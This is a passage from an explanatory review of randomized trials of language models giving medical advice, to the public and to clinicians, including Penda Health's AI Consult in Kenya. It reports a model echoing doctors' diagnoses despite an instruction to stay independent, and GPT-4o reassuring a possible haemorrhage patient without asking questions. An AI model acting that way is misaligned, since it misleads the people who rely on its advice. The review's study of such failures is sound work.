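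Participants chose the correct disposition in about 43% of responses, compared with 20% expected from guessing. None of the groups using a model did significantly better or worse than the control group. With 600 responses per group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is 5 or 6 percentage points, so the experiment rules out a large benefit or harm but could have missed a small one. All four groups tended to choose less urgent care than was needed.

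Disposition matters more for the patient than naming the condition, because it determines whether she gets treatment in time. Someone who goes to the emergency department with a haemorrhage is in the right place even if she thinks it is a migraine. But even without users, the models chose the correct disposition in only 56.3% of cases on average, so a participant who passed on every fact and followed the advice exactly would still have been wrong more than four times in ten. Llama 3 on its own was not significantly better at this than the people who used it. A good part of the problem with disposition was therefore the models' own errors, whereas the models had little room to improve at naming conditions.

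Some public statements about the experiment went further than these results. In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Rebecca Payne, the lead doctor on the study, warned that asking a language model about symptoms can be dangerous. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, considered the experiment together with Ramaswamy and colleagues' test of ChatGPT Health, and advised patients not to use public models for diagnosis or triage for now. A wrong answer from a chatbot can hurt someone, but people who searched the web chose the wrong level of care about as often, so the experiment does not show that searching the web is safer.

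### Where the right answer was lost

On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they had the whole scenario. In conversations with participants, they mentioned one about 69% of the time. The participants' final answers contained one at most 34.5% of the time. In 1,000 cases, that would be:

- 949 in which the model could name a relevant condition
- 686 in which it mentioned one to the user
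- 345 or fewer in which the user wrote one down

The model didn't mention about 28% of the correct answers in its conversations with users (1 − 686/949). Users left out about half of those it did mention when they gave their final answers (1 − 345/686), so more correct answers were lost after the model mentioned them than before.

These ratios are approximate because the three percentages do not track individual cases from one step to the next. Some participants probably named a relevant condition that the model had never mentioned, since the control group often did so without a model. The share of users who kept a correct suggestion could therefore be lower than half. The 34.5% is also the result for the best of three groups, not their average. The mention rates have margins of error of about 6 points, wider than the 4 or so that 600 conversations would normally give.

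The first loss may also include cases in which the user didn't ask for a diagnosis. In the test without users, the researchers asked each model to name the relevant conditions, but a participant who typed "what should I do?" might get sensible advice that didn't name a disease.

The second loss looks less surprising given how many conditions the models mentioned. They suggested an average of 2.21 per conversation, and only 34.0% of those suggestions were on the doctors' answer key. Participants then wrote down an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were on the key. Random picks from the models' suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so the participants' own judgement added very little.

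Suppose a chatbot tells someone their symptoms could be migraine or meningitis, and they write down one of the two. If meningitis is correct and they choose at random, they will discard the right answer half the time, about as often as participants in the experiment did. A doctor would say which of the two to worry about first, but the models often left that decision to the user, who was the least able to make it.

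Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition in 73.2% of conversations, the highest rate of the three models, but its users named the fewest relevant conditions. The difference in mention rates is within the margin of error, so the ranking could be due to chance. Still, there is no sign that mentioning relevant conditions more often led users to name them more often.

The scoring exaggerates the overall fall from 94.9% to 34.5%. Wrong guesses carried no penalty, so a longer list was more likely to score, and a model can easily produce one. Participants also had to explain their decision in their own words. One wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident", and an answer like that scores nothing unless it also names a disease. The need to name a disease could also explain some of the control group's lead, because people who had read a web page about a condition may have been more likely to write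 down its name.

### What the participants typed

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed to identify the condition. The participant mentioned more symptoms later in seven of these 16 conversations, sometimes because the model asked, but not in the other nine.

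In one of the gallstone conversations, the participant told Command R+ about the pain but not its location, severity or frequency. Those details point to gallstones, and the participant could still read them in the scenario. Like the woman who took her jaw pain to the dentist, the participant had the facts but did not know they mattered. Others asked closed questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which steered the model towards one explanation. One participant seems to have deliberately withheld information to check whether the model's suggestions fitted it.

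The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, they began with a correct answer and added wrong ones after the participant gave more detail. In two others, they wrote mostly about a minor term in the participant's message, "pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other. In one conversation, a model recommended a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency line to a participant in the UK. Participants sometimes recovered from such errors. In a kidney stone scenario, Llama 3 misread the symptoms at first, but the participant corrected it and reached the right conclusion.

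In the best-known example, from the haemorrhage scenario, two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) prints the replies. GPT-4o told one participant that it might be a migraine or a tension headache, and that painkillers and rest in a dark, quiet room could help. It told the other to go to the emergency room, because the symptoms could mean meningitis or bleeding in the brain. Bean told the newspaper that "very, very small words make very big differences".

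Only the second participant used the word "suddenly" to describe the headache. A severe headache that starts within seconds is a classic sign of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, while a migraine usually builds up more slowly, so the model was right to treat the second message as more serious. Its mistake was to reassure the first participant without asking how the headache began. The first message was alarming even without the word, because a stiff neck with sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis.

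Participants were not good at noticing that the models had not helped them. Those who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes, although they made no better decisions.

### Exam questions and simulated users as predictors

The experiment also let Bean and colleagues test predictive validity directly, by checking whether tests without real users would have predicted the results with them.

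The researchers searched MedQA for questions that mentioned the conditions on the doctors' lists, and found 236. Each model answered these, and the researchers compared its score on each topic with the results of the people who had used it for the matching scenario. Across the 30 pairings of ten scenarios and three models, the model's exam score was higher than its users' score for naming conditions in all 30, and higher than their score for disposition in 26. In several cases, a model got more than 80% of the exam questions right while fewer than 20% of its users' answers were correct. A model's exam score on a topic was largely unrelated to how well its users did on the matching scenario.

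Small numbers may explain part of this. Only six of the MedQA questions concerned tinnitus and ten concerned subarachnoid haemorrhage, so a single question could change a model's score by 10 to 17 points. Such noise hides real relationships. The comparison also included only three models, so it is weak evidence on whether models with higher exam scores make better assistants overall. It does show that a model can score high on a topic while its users get very poor results.

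The second predictor was a set of simulated users, like the simulated patients in interactive tests. The researchers told GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge, gave it a scenario, and let it consult each of the three models before answering the same two questions. They repeated this ten times for each scenario and model, for a total of 300 conversations. The simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the correct disposition in 57.3%, both well above the real participants' rates.

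An overly optimistic simulation could still be useful if it showed which scenarios people would find hard. Bean and colleagues checked this by fitting a line for each model that related simulated users' scores on the ten scenarios to real users' scores. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated users did 10 points better on one scenario than on another, real users did too. A slope of 0 would mean the simulated scores did not help predict the real ones.

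| Model consulted | Slope for disposition | Slope for naming a relevant condition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

Simulated users' performance predicted real users' performance weakly at best for disposition, and not at all for naming conditions. Each slope was estimated from only ten scenarios, so the intervals are wide and a weak relationship remains possible, but all six intervals exclude a slope of 1.

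The simulated users also behaved much too similarly. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten or none chose the correct disposition. One model playing the same patient ten times does nearly the same thing each time, while sixty people given the same scenario leave out different facts and draw different conclusions.

*Lost in Simulation* (2026) reported similar differences between simulated and human users outside medicine. Simulated users asked questions in 18.8% of their turns, compared with 9.8% for human users, and were polite about twice as often, although their conversations were similar in length. Telling the simulated users to be less polite reduced some of the differences, so better instructions might also make simulated patients more realistic. Bean and colleagues tried only one set of instructions, adapted from an existing medical test.

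Despite this result, tests with simulated patients, such as Hx2Dx and KlinikeBench, are still a reasonable way to compare models as interviewers. They score the diagnosis that the model itself reaches, but they leave out the last step, in which a person reads the reply and decides what to do. Participants lost the most correct answers at that step.

### Objections to the experiment

The three models date from 2024, and current ones are much stronger. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but doubt that their users would do better as a result. Their doubt is more convincing for naming conditions than for disposition. The old models already named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, so extra medical knowledge could add little. They had much more room to improve on disposition, and a model that judged urgency better might raise its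 users' scores even if it talked to them in the same way.

Newer models could also behave differently in conversation, for instance by asking more questions or mentioning the most dangerous possibility first. The models that Hua and colleagues tested in July 2026 still tended to give advice before asking questions, but a short instruction changed that.

Nobody in the experiment was ill. Participants earned £2.25 for imagining symptoms they had read about, and had little reason to press a chatbot for a better answer. A frightened person might try harder, or might think less clearly. Real patients can say where it hurts without searching a page of text, but participants could copy the doctors' wording into the chat. Bean and colleagues used invented cases to avoid putting anyone at risk, and the control group had to imagine the same illnesses. That makes the comparison between groups fair,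 but we can't tell from it whether 43% is a realistic figure for sick people.

The experiment also used only ten scenarios. The 2,400 responses give precise averages for those ten, but a different ten could have produced a different result. The researchers chose common conditions with familiar symptoms, for which a web search works well. They acknowledge that the results might differ for rare diseases or unusual symptoms, where a search engine may return nothing useful and a model's wide knowledge could help more.

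The last objection is that the control group was too strong a comparison, because its members could search the web and often ended up on the NHS website. But how much a chatbot helps depends on what people would otherwise use, and in the UK that includes a free and carefully written public website. In a country without one, the same models might have come out ahead. The comparison would also be harder to repeat now, because search engines rarely showed AI-written summaries at the time, and a control group today would probably read many of them.

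### Newer models and people with their own symptoms

In another randomized trial, *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, members of the public judged the urgency of cases before and after getting help from either ChatGPT or Ada, an app that asks about symptoms and then recommends a level of care. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada but barely changed with ChatGPT, from 54.8% to 54.2%.

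The difference came from cases in which the patient could safely stay at home. People identified 13.1% of these correctly before using Ada and 36.9% afterwards. With ChatGPT, the share fell from 16.3% to 8.1%, so using it made people more likely to seek care they did not need. Both groups seemed to get better at recognising emergencies (ChatGPT users went from 68.2% to 90.9%), but neither improvement was statistically significant.

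This trial supports Bean and colleagues' finding that a general chatbot gave no overall benefit, but also shows that an app built to interview people, such as Ada, can help. Even so, participants often ignored the app's good advice. When they started with the wrong answer and Ada gave the right one, they switched to the right answer in only 63 of 170 cases (37%).

Google has run the largest studies of people with their own health problems. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 130 people took a question of their own to two chatbots. One was unmodified Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the other was a version the researchers had trained to ask for missing details. Participants rated the version that asked questions as more helpful and better suited to their situation. In earlier interviews, people said they valued such questions even if the answer came several turns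 later. The researchers measured what people liked, but not whether the answers were correct.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) measured diagnostic accuracy. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 users of the Fitbit app in the United States described their symptoms to one of five versions of Gemini, assigned at random. One version let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and two of those four followed the standard questions that medical students learn. The researchers compared the lists with the diagnoses that 1,228 participants said they had received from a clinician.

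All four interviewing versions were significantly more accurate than the user-led one, by about 28% on average. The two with standard questions included the reported diagnosis among their first five suggestions 77.5% of the time. The two that chose their own questions did so 72.1% of the time, but the difference was not significant. These results suggest that much of the first loss in Bean and colleagues' experiment is avoidable, because a model that asks for the missing facts gives real patients better answers.

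The accuracy figures probably overstate how accurate the chatbot would be in everyday use. For the sample that clinicians reviewed, Breda and colleagues removed conversations that contained too little information for any medical assessment. This excluded users who told the chatbot almost nothing, a common problem among Bean's participants. Fewer than one in ten participants reported a diagnosis, and some of them already had it when they started chatting, so they may have described their symptoms with it in mind. The researchers also found that Gemini's lists were more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same transcripts, but the clinicians could not ask any questions.

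Breda and colleagues scored Gemini's list of five diagnoses, not the conclusions users drew from it. In Bean's experiment, people did badly with lists half that long. All five groups in the Fitbit study used AI, so the study cannot show whether any version was better than a web search.

Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, tested a less ambitious use of AI, helping patients prepare for a doctor's visit. Participants who were about to see a doctor chatted with one of two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash. One version guided them through their symptoms, what to expect and what to ask, while the other had only minimal instructions. Among those who answered a survey afterwards, 73.8% of the guided users felt prepared for the visit, compared with 57.0% of the others. Clinicians also rated the guided conversations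 as more complete.

Clinicians' ratings of a conversation did not correlate significantly with the user's own rating. People could feel well prepared after a conversation that a doctor considered thin, and vice versa. Studies that rely on satisfaction, including Sayres and colleagues' comparison, therefore call for caution. The survey also covered a small part of the original sample. Tan and colleagues randomized 5,960 people, but analysed conversations from only 802 and had survey answers for 460 of the 866 conversations.

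None of these experiments settles whether a current model helps members of the public make better decisions about their care than they would make without it. Bean and colleagues had a control group and scored people's decisions, but used older models and invented illnesses. Google's studies used real symptoms and somewhat newer models, but had no group without AI and did not test whether people chose the right level of care. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of the wider literature, found that experiments on trust in medical chatbots mostly record what people say they would do. To find out whether someone like the woman with the headache would go to hospital that day, researchers would have to assign people with real symptoms to a current model or to their usual sources, then record where they went.

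## Randomized experiments with clinicians on written cases

In some trials, a model's help improved doctors' answers. But when researchers also tested the model alone, doctors using it did no better than the model on average, and in one trial they did much worse. Doctors should be better at using a model than members of the public, who often ignored a chatbot's correct suggestions, partly because they could not judge which ones to believe. Doctors know which details matter and can check an answer against their own training.

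### GPT-4 as a diagnostic aid

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial that others have built on. In late 2023, 50 American doctors, about half of them residents, had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 through ChatGPT as well as their usual resources, such as Google or the medical reference UpToDate. The rest could use their usual resources but no language models.

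The cases described real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have seen them in training. For each case, the doctor named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely, and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored each answer out of 19 points without knowing which group had written it.

The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. After adjustment, the doctors with GPT-4 were 2 percentage points ahead (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), so the model may have helped a little but not a great deal. The researchers also ran each case through GPT-4 themselves three times. Its median score was 92%, which was 16 points higher than that of the doctors without it after adjustment (interval 2 to 30).

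Every doctor in the GPT-4 group whose transcript survived had used the model, so lack of use doesn't explain their 76% score. Goh and colleagues suggest that the prompts made a difference, because they had refined their own over several rounds while the doctors received no training in writing one. Doctors may also have stuck to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. But as *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out, the trial did not test any of these explanations.

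The scoring may account for part of the gap. Twelve of the 19 points were given for listing findings for and against each diagnosis, and only two for the final diagnosis. A missing finding scored zero, so a doctor spending about nine minutes on a case may have lost points for leaving out something too obvious to write down, while a model readily fills in every box. On the final diagnosis alone, doctors with GPT-4 had 1.4 times the odds of a better answer compared with doctors without it, but the confidence interval, from 0.7 to 2.8, is too wide to show whether the model helped.

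### Decisions about what to do next

The same group tested management decisions in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025). The researchers randomly assigned 92 doctors to work on five cases with or without GPT-4. They released each case in stages, and the doctors could not change earlier answers. One case concerned a lung nodule found by accident, where the right plan can depend on whether the patient is likely to come back for a scan and how long they are expected to live.

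Doctors with GPT-4 did better this time, averaging 43.0% compared with 35.7% for those without it, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the doctors using it. The scores look low because an expert panel assigned points to every answer it considered reasonable, and nobody would list them all. An earlier version of the article, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024), says that 40% is neither a pass nor a fail.

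This scoring rewards long answers, especially because wrong statements lose no points. When the researchers adjusted for answer length, the advantage fell to 3.7 points (0.7 to 6.7). This may overcorrect, since a doctor who uses a helpful reminder from the model will also write a longer answer. The doctors with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes more on each case, but adjusting for time reduced the advantage only to 5.4 points.

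It is less clear that the plans doctors wrote with GPT-4 were safer. Graders judged that 4.2% of the answers written with GPT-4 had a high likelihood of causing harm, compared with 2.9% of those written without it. For a medium likelihood of harm, the figures were 8.5% and 11.4%. The researchers concluded that there was little or no difference in the likelihood of harm.

*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026) suggests that differences in the tasks, the information available, the scoring, or how the doctors used the model may explain the two trials' different results. The results may also be closer than they look, because a true benefit of about 5 points would fit both confidence intervals, although the two scoring systems are not strictly comparable. The trials differ more clearly in how the doctors compared with the model alone, which they matched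 on management but scored well below on diagnosis.

### How a doctor and a model can score below the model

Suppose a doctor working alone is right in 75% of cases and a model is right in 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 cases, there would be:

- 675 in which both are right
- 225 in which only the model is right
- 75 in which only the doctor is right
- 25 in which both are wrong

The doctor forms an opinion, reads the model's advice and then decides. When both are right, the answer stays right. The result therefore depends on how often the doctor accepts the model's advice in the 225 cases where only the model is right and the 75 where only the doctor is right. If the doctor accepts 60% of the good advice and 40% of the bad, they will be right in 675 + 135 + 45 = 855 of the 1,000 cases, or 85.5%, compared with 75% for the doctor alone and 90% for the model.

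| Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted | Cases right, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 750 |
| 60% | 80% | 825 |
| 60% | 40% | 855 |
| 100% | 100% | 900 |
| 80% | 20% | 915 |
| 100% | 0% | 975 |

Rejecting good advice is called under-reliance, and accepting bad advice is called over-reliance or automation bias. To be more accurate than the model, the doctor has to correct more cases by rejecting bad advice than they get wrong by rejecting good advice. Good advice comes up three times as often here, so even a doctor who rejected all the bad advice would fall below the model's 90% accuracy after rejecting more than a third of the good advice. Doctors have to be more selective about overruling models as the models improve. If the model were right 97% of the time, the same doctor could reject only about 9% of the good advice before becoming less accurate than the model.

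If the doctor and the model tend to fail on the same difficult cases, there are fewer than 75 cases that only the doctor gets right, so the doctor has less to add.

The pattern in the example is common. According to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments, not all of them medical, that compared people, AI and the two together. On average, people with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of people or AI alone. Medical Economics describes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies that similarly found that doctors with AI did not outperform AI alone.

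### Radiologists who misjudged what the AI added

To find out why doctors working with AI do worse than the better of the two would alone, researchers need to know what the same doctor would say with and without the AI. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, collected this information from radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was an image classifier, not a language model, and gave a probability for each abnormality.

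The researchers recruited 227 radiologists and used the records of 324 past patients. They varied whether radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. Some radiologists read the same X-rays under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart. The researchers judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of these abnormalities have no definitive test.

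The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI predicted with high confidence that an abnormality was absent, and got worse when its prediction was uncertain. Having the clinical history, which the AI was not given, improved the radiologists' accuracy, so they had useful information to contribute. The researchers estimated that an ideal combination of radiologists and AI would have been more accurate than 86% of the radiologists.

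Agarwal and colleagues then estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source, using a version of Bayes' rule:

log(odds after) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds before)

A person who combined the evidence correctly would have b and d both equal to 1. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI's evidence and 0.88 for their own. In the earlier example of the woman with the headache, a finding with a likelihood ratio of 8 raised a 10% chance of disease to 47%. Someone with the radiologists' weights would raise that 10% to only about 20%.

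This mistake alone could not have made the radiologists less accurate, because their estimates would still have moved in the right direction, just not far enough. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the losses to a second mistake. The radiologists treated the AI's prediction as separate evidence, even though it was based on the same X-ray they had read.

Radiologists can misread an AI's prediction if they ignore the overlap between its information and their own. Suppose 20% of all patients have some abnormality, and the AI gives this patient a 35% chance of having it. Taken alone, that would be a reason for concern. But the radiologist has already noticed a faint shadow, and the AI usually gives patients with such a shadow about a 60% chance. The radiologist should therefore lower their estimate, but one who ignores the overlap will raise it. The data fit this account, since radiologists raised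 their estimates on average when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, although correct updating would have lowered them.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, cases should usually go to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and seldom to a radiologist with AI help. That conclusion may not apply to language models, which give reasons and answer questions, whereas the classifier gave only a number. The effect of AI help also varied considerably among radiologists, and 48% of them improved with it. Neither their experience nor their accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who would improve.

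### Doctors given wrong advice

Relying too little on the model was the larger problem in the radiology experiment, but doctors can also trust a model too much. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could choose to read recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For a random half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three cases.

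The doctors who received unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points. The rates for the top diagnosis were 90.5% and 76.1%. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the flawed advice lowered scores by about 28 points in each case where doctors could see it. At that rate, a model that made such errors in 10% of cases, instead of half, would lower the overall score by about 3 points. The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether doctors would do better without AI than with a model that is sometimes wrong.

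A drop in scores also does not prove that the doctors trusted ChatGPT too much. It is reasonable to rely on a source that is usually right, even though doing so will sometimes lead to errors. To identify excessive trust, researchers would have to compare how often doctors accepted good and bad advice, as in the example with 1,000 cases. The trial does show that doctors could still be misled by deliberately planted errors after a 20-hour course.

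Doctors had more success catching AI errors in a randomized trial of Google's AMIE, *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026). Nine general cardiologists used clinical data, including written scan results, to assess 107 patients with suspected heart muscle disease. They reported that 6.5% of AMIE's responses contained clinically significant hallucinations (made-up statements). They usually noticed these, and their assessments contained fewer errors overall with AMIE than without it. Many of the hallucinations were mild, such as assuming the patient's sex, and could be checked against the file. A plausible but wrong diagnosis, like those in Qazi's trial, is harder to check.

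Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026) summarises a review of 45 studies, which found that a model's explanations can increase trust in AI but can also lead clinicians to trust incorrect recommendations. Experienced clinicians seemed to gain less from AI than others, though not in every study. This may be partly because they have less to learn from it, but Medical Economics also reports that highly trained experts are the most likely to override an algorithm, even after being told it is more accurate.

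### Redesigning how doctor and model work together

If doctors get little out of ChatGPT because they don't know how to use it, a better procedure might help. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to follow a set routine. The doctor and the model each analysed the case. The model then produced a table showing where they agreed and disagreed, with a short critique of each diagnosis. The doctor could discuss the table before giving a final answer.

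The researchers tested two ways of using the model with 70 American doctors in the winter of 2024–25, using the six cases and scoring from Goh's diagnostic trial. In one, the doctor read the model's analysis first. In the other, the doctor answered first and then used the model for a second opinion.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors before using the model | 75% |
| Doctors who used it as a second opinion | 82% |
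| Doctors who read its analysis first | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

Both versions raised scores, with no significant overall difference between them. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the doctors who read the model's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who used it as a second opinion.

The baseline of 75% complicates the comparison. It comes from the first answers of the doctors in the second-opinion group, who knew they could revise them later. They may have put less effort into these answers, and some of their later improvement may have come simply from looking at the case again. The study had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI.

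Everett and colleagues' trial also had no group using ordinary ChatGPT. They credit the redesign for the improvement because doctors with ordinary access in Goh's trial had scored about the same as those without. But Everett's participants had more practice with AI. Only 8% had never used it, while about a third of the doctors in Goh's trial had used it once at most. The redesign plausibly explains the better result, but confirming this would require a trial that directly compares the two ways of working.

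In the second-opinion version, Everett and colleagues instructed the model to ignore the doctor's answers when making its own analysis, but it did not always do so. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it was given them, and only 3% when it was not. If a doctor had written "migraine" for the woman with the headache, the model might have been more likely to agree when an independent opinion would have been most useful.

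For the final diagnosis and next steps, the model's second opinion raised the doctor's score in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. Nearly all the doctors said the model's recommendations made them more confident in their list of diagnoses, so their confidence was a poor guide to whether the second opinion had helped in a particular case.

How the advice is presented may matter as much as the order. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) describes a radiology experiment in which the improvement in doctors' accuracy depended on the format of the model's explanation. The model's standard output raised accuracy by 5.0 points and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant.

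Training is another possible solution. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites recent work suggesting that models help doctors more when the doctors have learned about AI or follow a collaborative procedure. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* is a trial of 60 doctors who had all received AI training. Because all of them were trained, the trial can show whether trained doctors benefit from a model, but not how much of the benefit comes from the training.

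### What the written cases leave out

The evidence on diagnosis comes from very few cases. Goh's trial and Everett's used the same six, so any feature of those cases that suited GPT-4 would have affected both results. The management trial used five cases. Most participants in these three trials were internal medicine doctors from a small number of American academic hospitals, and they had volunteered for a study of AI.

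The models tested are also old. Everett and colleagues published their results in 2026 but used GPT-4, which dates from 2023. Current models would probably score higher alone, and doctors who accepted most of their advice would probably do better too. These trials cannot show whether doctors would accept advice from a model that is rarely wrong.

Like exam vignettes, the written cases include the patient's history, so the doctor doesn't have to take it. A model could help by suggesting a question for the patient, such as whether chewing hurts, but a trial can't measure that benefit if the case already includes the answer.

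The copilot study came closer to testing this. Doctors held simulated consultations in which a voice-based assistant made suggestions before they had finished gathering information. The researchers found signs of over-reliance here too. A wrong suggestion at that stage could change which questions the doctor asks next, and therefore what the doctor knows when deciding.

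## Trials in working clinics

Written cases cannot show whether a model's help makes anyone healthier, because they have no patients to follow up. Since 2025, researchers have tested models in clinics in Kenya, Nigeria and the United States. Reviewers who read the clinicians' notes generally rated care as better when clinicians had a model's help. In the one large trial that followed patients, the patients did about equally well whether or not their clinicians had that help, though the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

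### AI Consult

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and a year of supervised internship, and often have no doctor nearby to ask. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe AI Consult, a tool that Penda built into its electronic record system. Whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the history, diagnosis or medicines, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o. In about three seconds, it displays one of three colours:

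- Green means no concerns.
- Yellow means moderate concerns, which the clinician can choose to read.
- Red means a serious safety concern. It opens a warning that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing.

The clinician still makes every decision. An earlier version gave advice only on request, and clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits.

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes one of the tool's successes. A clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. The tool showed a yellow warning to check his heart because his pulse was fast. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who found a heart defect.

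In that case, the clue was already in the notes. But if the woman with the headache came to Penda and nobody asked about her jaw, GPT-4o would have to detect the missing question. In early testing, the tool gave so many red warnings about gaps in patients' histories that Penda made its criteria more lenient. The questions it flagged as missing were reasonable, but asking them all would have changed the clinicians' routine too much.

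### Fewer errors in the notes

From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinical officers in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared nearly 40,000 visits with and without the tool. For a random sample of 5,666 visits, physicians rated the notes on a five-point scale without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. A score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

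| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 22% to 41% |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 1% to 19% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% |

The researchers calculate that the tool prevented one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. This implies that the raters found diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% without it and 49% with it.

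These results exclude the first month, when treatment errors fell by a statistically insignificant 4%. At first, clinicians with the tool left about as many red warnings unresolved as the comparison group, for whom the software ran silently. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and showed clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool, compared with 40% in the other group. The model was the same throughout, so a test of GPT-4o alone could not have predicted this change.

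Some of the reduction in errors may reflect better record-keeping. By the end of the study, the typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. If a clinical officer asks about jaw pain but doesn't write down the answer, a rater may assume the question wasn't asked and count an error. A tool that prompts the officer to record the answer prevents that error without changing the patient's care. This explanation fits the finding that history-taking errors fell the most, but it accounts less well for the drop in inappropriate prescriptions.

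When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than chance would predict. Random disagreement would be more likely to hide a real difference than to create one. OpenAI funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis.

Penda also telephoned patients eight days after their visit. Among those it reached, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. The difference was not significant, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was also a poor guide to the quality of their care. Among patients whose prescriptions the raters considered inappropriate, 7.9% did so, compared with 12.3% of those with appropriate prescriptions, perhaps because the former had received the medicine they wanted.

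One patient in each group died in a case that staff reported as a safety concern. The model produced a red warning in both cases. The clinician in the comparison group could not see the warning, and nobody knows whether the clinician in the AI group saw theirs. Korom and colleagues judged both deaths potentially preventable and found no case in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm.

### A randomized trial of treatment failure

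Four days after that study ended, a larger team began a trial to test whether AI Consult helped patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. The team enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice, but had no role in the trial.

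This was a cluster-randomized trial, in which the researchers randomized clinicians rather than individual patients. If a clinician had used the tool for only some patients, what they learned from it could have affected how they treated patients in the comparison group.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and events such as a missed diagnosis, a harmful prescription or death. Research staff telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events without knowing which group each patient was in.

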